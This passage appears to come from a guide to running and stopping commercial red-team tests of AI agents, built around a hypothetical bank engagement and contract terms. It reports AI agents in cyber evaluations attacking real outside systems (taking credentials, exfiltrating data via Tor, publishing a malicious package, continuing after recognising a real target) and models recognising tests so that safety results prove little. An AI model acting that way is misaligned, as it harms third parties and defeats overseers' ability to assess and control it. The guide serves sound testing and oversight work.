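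2. Confirm that they have stopped by watching the target's own logs for 15 minutes. Messages already in a queue can keep arriving after the tester's screen shows that a job has ended.
3. Preserve the evidence. Save the logs, the times and the agent's version and settings, but don't copy illegal images or extra personal data.
4. Phone the named contact, then confirm in writing. If saving the logs will take more than a few minutes, a colleague should make the call meanwhile.
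5. Revoke credentials. The client disables the testers' logins and keys, and the tester cuts off its attacking machines.
6. Check reporting duties. The client's lawyers consider regulators and customers, while the tester checks its contract and insurance policy for notice deadlines.
7. Secure the data, or return it and delete the tester's copies if the client instructs this and no legal duty requires the tester to keep them.
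8. Record what the tester did and didn't test, who stopped the work and why.

AISI's response to its agents' attacks on outsiders in July 2026 followed much of this order. Its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes. AISI then stopped that run and all related evaluations, and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, so the shutdown came too late to prevent what they did in those three days.

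Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on Thursday 23 July, the day it first saw signs that its models might have reached the internet. It identified three incidents on Friday but didn't notify its evaluation partner and the three affected organisations until Monday. In the most serious incident, a model had taken passwords or similar credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they had no reason to change anything over the weekend. The bank's tester should have a weekend phone number for every outside owner.

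#### What an attack leaves behind

Stopping the attacker doesn't remove what it has planted. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The bank's tester could leave a hidden instruction in a help page, where it would keep working after every script had stopped.

If the bank's permission has lapsed, logging back in to remove what the tester planted is itself unauthorised access. The tester can instead send the bank a list of every item, with exact locations, for the bank's engineers to remove. If the engineers need help, the bank can sign a short permission that covers only the clean-up.

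The tester also cannot rely on an attacking agent to stop by itself. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real system and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application.

#### Checking how far the problem went

The first count of affected systems may be too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first review missed the fourth incident because the AI agent choosing which transcripts to scan overlooked a set with internet access. Staff noticed the gap only while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic found no other case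 as serious.

A commercial tester should call its first report of an incident provisional and give a date for the next report. The bank's test has at most 6,000 conversations, so a script can check every account number in all of them.

### Contract rights that make stopping possible

Superagent's standard agreement shows why a notice period isn't enough. Either side can end the contract with 30 days' written notice, or for a serious breach that the other side hasn't fixed within 30 days of being told. The bank's test lasts 26 days, from 3 to 28 May, so even if the bank gave notice on the first morning, the contract would still be running on 1 June. A faulty agent paying out $200,000 a night would pay out $6 million in 30 nights.

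In practice, either party can stop the attacks during a notice period. Superagent's clients, for example, manage their tests through a dashboard, and a client could also change the agent's password. But a party that stops without the right to do so may be in breach, and fear of losing the fee could make it hesitate.

Superagent reserves the right to suspend or end a client's access immediately. Its grounds include missing authorisation, sensitive personal data, illegal activity, a security risk to Superagent's service or other customers, and unpaid fees. Damage to the client's live system or to a supplier isn't listed, and the client has no matching right.

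The bank and the tester could agree on something closer to this:

> Either side may pause or suspend all or part of the test at once, by phone, if it honestly believes continuing may be unsafe, unlawful or outside a permission. It will confirm its reasons in writing within one working day. A stop made in good faith is not a breach, even if the alarm proves false, and the bank will not reduce payment for completed work because of it. The tester bears the cost of a stop caused by its own mistake. Either side may end the contract at once for fraud, an instruction to break the law or a demand for a false report, and for any other serious breach the other side does not fix within three working days of notice. The bank may also end it at any time without giving a reason. If the contract ends early through no fault of the tester, the bank will pay $6,000 for each working day the tester has worked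 or has lost because of the bank, plus $12,000 for a partial report, up to the full fee. The tester may warn the owner of any outside system the test has affected. The terms on confidentiality, personal data, publicity, liability, insurance and payment continue after the contract ends.

The bank may worry that a tester who is behind schedule will invent an alarm. Requiring written reasons and making the tester pay for its own mistakes both discourage this. Only the bank may leave without a reason (termination for convenience), because it has a launch date to meet and the tester might otherwise drop the work for a better-paid job.

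That right also lets the bank end a test while the results still look good. If a refund attack has a 1 in 200 chance of working on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails every time is about 47% over 150 attempts but only about 5% over 600. A client who stops at 150 may get a clean record through luck. The partial report should therefore state who ended the test, when, and how many planned attempts remained.

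The contract terms that survive termination must leave enough time to recover the evidence. Superagent's clients have 30 days after termination to export their reports, and can delete test records through the dashboard at any time. A tester should keep its own log, containing no customer data, of when each attack started and stopped, in case someone later disputes how quickly the tester reacted.

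### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Sometimes a tester can't interpret the results, even with every permission and a cooperative client. For this reason, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after its preliminary tests in January 2026, in which the model's output repeatedly included remarks that it was being tested.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good behaviour during testing may not mean that it is safe. Apollo co-wrote the summary of its work in Anthropic's February system card. The summary says that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

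In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Counting how often the model mentions being tested isn't a reliable way to measure this recognition. In AISI's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, but it could identify far more of them as tests when asked.

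Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, also quoted by thezvi, thought the likely cause was that evaluations share easily recognised language. If so, more realistic tests might help. Apollo Research has since warned that the problem could undermine safety assessments required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, so it also affects clients who commission tests for compliance.

Another evaluator, METR (2026), did give an opinion about the same model. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness. METR was judging Anthropic's written case, with access to an unredacted version and other materials, while Apollo was deciding what its own preliminary tests could support. METR's opinion therefore doesn't show that Apollo was too cautious.

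#### Why this differs from a dispute

In its summary, Apollo doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, hiding anything or asking for an unlawful test. Anthropic said it remained interested in further testing with Apollo. If the same thing happened under a commercial contract, neither side would need to send a breach notice or set a cure period. The client would pay for the completed work, and the two sides could plan a better test.

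The tester should record what kind of problem it had. If it withdrew because the client wanted a finding removed, describing the results as "inconclusive" would protect the client and mislead readers. It would also be unfair to the client to describe an inconclusive test as a withdrawal "over safety concerns".

#### Criticism of the disclosure

thezvi interprets the summary as meaning that Apollo wasn't given enough time, and points out that it doesn't specify how long Apollo had. He worries that Anthropic welcomes outside testing only if testers can finish in three days. The three days come from AISI's test of the model, and the summary doesn't mention a deadline for Apollo, so this is his inference. It is a reasonable one, though. The system card's first listed correction is dated 6 February, so Anthropic had published the card within 13 days of first giving Apollo access on 24 January.

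The summary is also a single paragraph in a document of more than 200 pages, so a hurried reader could miss it. But it includes the most important sentence, the warning about evidence. Without that warning, someone could have quoted "no egregious misalignment" as a clean result. The summary would have been even better with Apollo's deadline and an estimate of the extra time needed.

#### The same problem at the bank

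Suppose the bank's agent remarks that a customer "appears to be a test account" in 240 of 600 refund attempts. All 12 successful attacks come from the other 360, so the success rate there is 3.3%, compared with 2% overall. If the remarks made no difference, the chance of all 12 falling among those 360 would be about 0.2%.

The tester should report both rates, though the 3.3% may still be too low, since the agent could recognise a test without mentioning it. The tester should also make the invented customers' records more realistic. If that doesn't help, the tester can withhold its conclusion about refunds and report the rest, without withdrawing from the whole engagement.

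### What the tester may say afterwards

A partial report gives the client whatever the tester learned before stopping. Successful attacks are still full evidence of a flaw. If the system issues a forbidden refund on day 2, the flaw exists even if the test ends on day 3. Stopping early makes failed attacks much less informative, because fewer attempts rule out less. The report should give the planned and actual numbers of attempts side by side and mark any finding that a person hasn't checked.

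Sometimes the tester can offer only a limitation statement, as Apollo did. The statement should cover what access the tester had, what they did, why they reached no conclusion and what they would need to reach one. If it includes a reassuring result, it should also explain why that result proves little.

The tester may also have to correct its earlier statements. METR (2026), which reviewed two versions of Anthropic's risk report, promised to publish an updated review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. A commercial tester can ask for the right to tell recipients of an interim report to stop relying on it. That right matters if the bank sent early results to a regulator and the tester then discovered that the logs were incomplete.

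Otherwise, confidentiality usually prevents the tester from publicly announcing that it has left or hinting at the reason. The bank can't advertise the test as completed. If a prospective client asks about the bank, the tester can decline to discuss any client. Confidentiality doesn't justify lying, so the tester shouldn't sign a joint statement that the work "ended as planned" if it didn't.

The law still permits or requires some reports whatever the contract says, such as a processor's notice of a data breach, a response to a court order or a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law. Since the law often doesn't require a tester to warn an injured outsider, the draft clause expressly permits the tester to call the refund supplier. AISI contacted GitHub, which its agents had misused, before publishing its account of what happened, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had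 approached.

### The provider suspends the bank's account on day 6

In this version of the bank's test, Anthropic has authorised the attacks from one named account, and the first five days go as planned. On Monday 10 May, the sixth working day, the account stops working.

| Time on 10 May | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:05 a.m. | The first attack of the day fails, and Anthropic notifies the bank that it has suspended the test account |
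| 9:10 a.m. | The test leader stops every run, including a script that keeps retrying |
| 9:25 a.m. | The logs show no new requests, and the tester saves them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The test leader phones the bank's contact, who disables the account's keys and calls the person Anthropic named for such problems |
| 11 a.m. | The tester sends written notice that it has suspended all tests that use Claude |
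| 2 p.m. | The security chief, who is sponsoring the test, asks the tester to continue through three new accounts |

The security chief may believe that an automated filter made a mistake, and may be right. But Anthropic authorised only the named account, and its policy forbids using another account to get around a ban. New accounts could also lead Anthropic to suspend the bank's other tools and the testing firm's own access. The test leader replies that afternoon, with a copy to the chief operating officer:

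> We can't continue through new accounts, because Anthropic has authorised this test only from the account it has suspended. Please confirm by noon on Wednesday 12 May that the bank withdraws its request to use them. We suggest asking Anthropic to restore the account or to approve a replacement in writing. Meanwhile, we can test the copy's refund limits with a script that doesn't use Claude. If the bank still wants us to use unapproved accounts after that deadline, we will have to end the engagement.

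One bad request isn't enough reason to leave, since the security chief may not know Anthropic's rules. The script keeps the staff busy on work the bank needs anyway. The testers don't have to report the request to Anthropic, but if Anthropic asks whether they used other accounts, they must be able to answer truthfully that they didn't.

#### If the bank withdraws the request

If the chief operating officer cancels the request on Tuesday and Anthropic restores the account in time for work on Monday 17 May, the bank will have lost five working days of attacks on the agent. Allowing for Memorial Day on 31 May, the test can finish on 7 June, as long as every owner has given permission until 11 June as planned.

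Before restarting, the tester confirms that the model version and settings haven't changed, sends one harmless message and repeats a sample of the earlier attacks. If the success rates have shifted sharply, the tester reports the results from before and after the suspension separately. The bank should also ask Anthropic what triggered the suspension, so the same attack doesn't trigger another one.

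#### If the bank insists

Suppose instead that the chief operating officer backs the security chief and the deadline passes. The tester withdraws on Wednesday 12 May because the bank won't obtain the missing permission. Under the draft clause, the bank owes $30,000 for the first five days, $18,000 for the next three and $12,000 for the partial report. The total is $60,000, half the original fee.

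The tester has completed 1,500 of the 6,000 planned conversations with the agent:

| Tests | Planned attempts | Actual attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate if every attempt failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four refund attacks | 600 | 150 | 2.0%, instead of 0.5% |
| Each of the other eight attacks | 300 | 75 | 3.9%, instead of 1.0% |
| Attacks of the tester's choice | 1,200 | 300 | None, because the attacks differ |

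One refund attack worked three times in its 150 attempts, and no attack exposed another customer's data. The partial report might begin:

> We attacked version 4.2 of the bank's customer-service agent from 3 to 7 May 2027. We stopped on 10 May because the model provider had suspended the test account, and we ended the engagement on 12 May because we did not have permission to continue. One attack obtained a forbidden refund in three of 150 attempts. We saw no exposure of another customer's data, but this does not show that customer data is safe, because we made only a quarter of the planned attempts and did not run the check on the live system.

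The chief operating officer can still use the report for one of the two decisions due by 30 June. The agent can pay a forbidden refund, so staff must approve every refund if the agent launches. The bank doesn't yet have the evidence it wanted about customer data, and another firm would need Anthropic's permission to finish the tests that would provide it.
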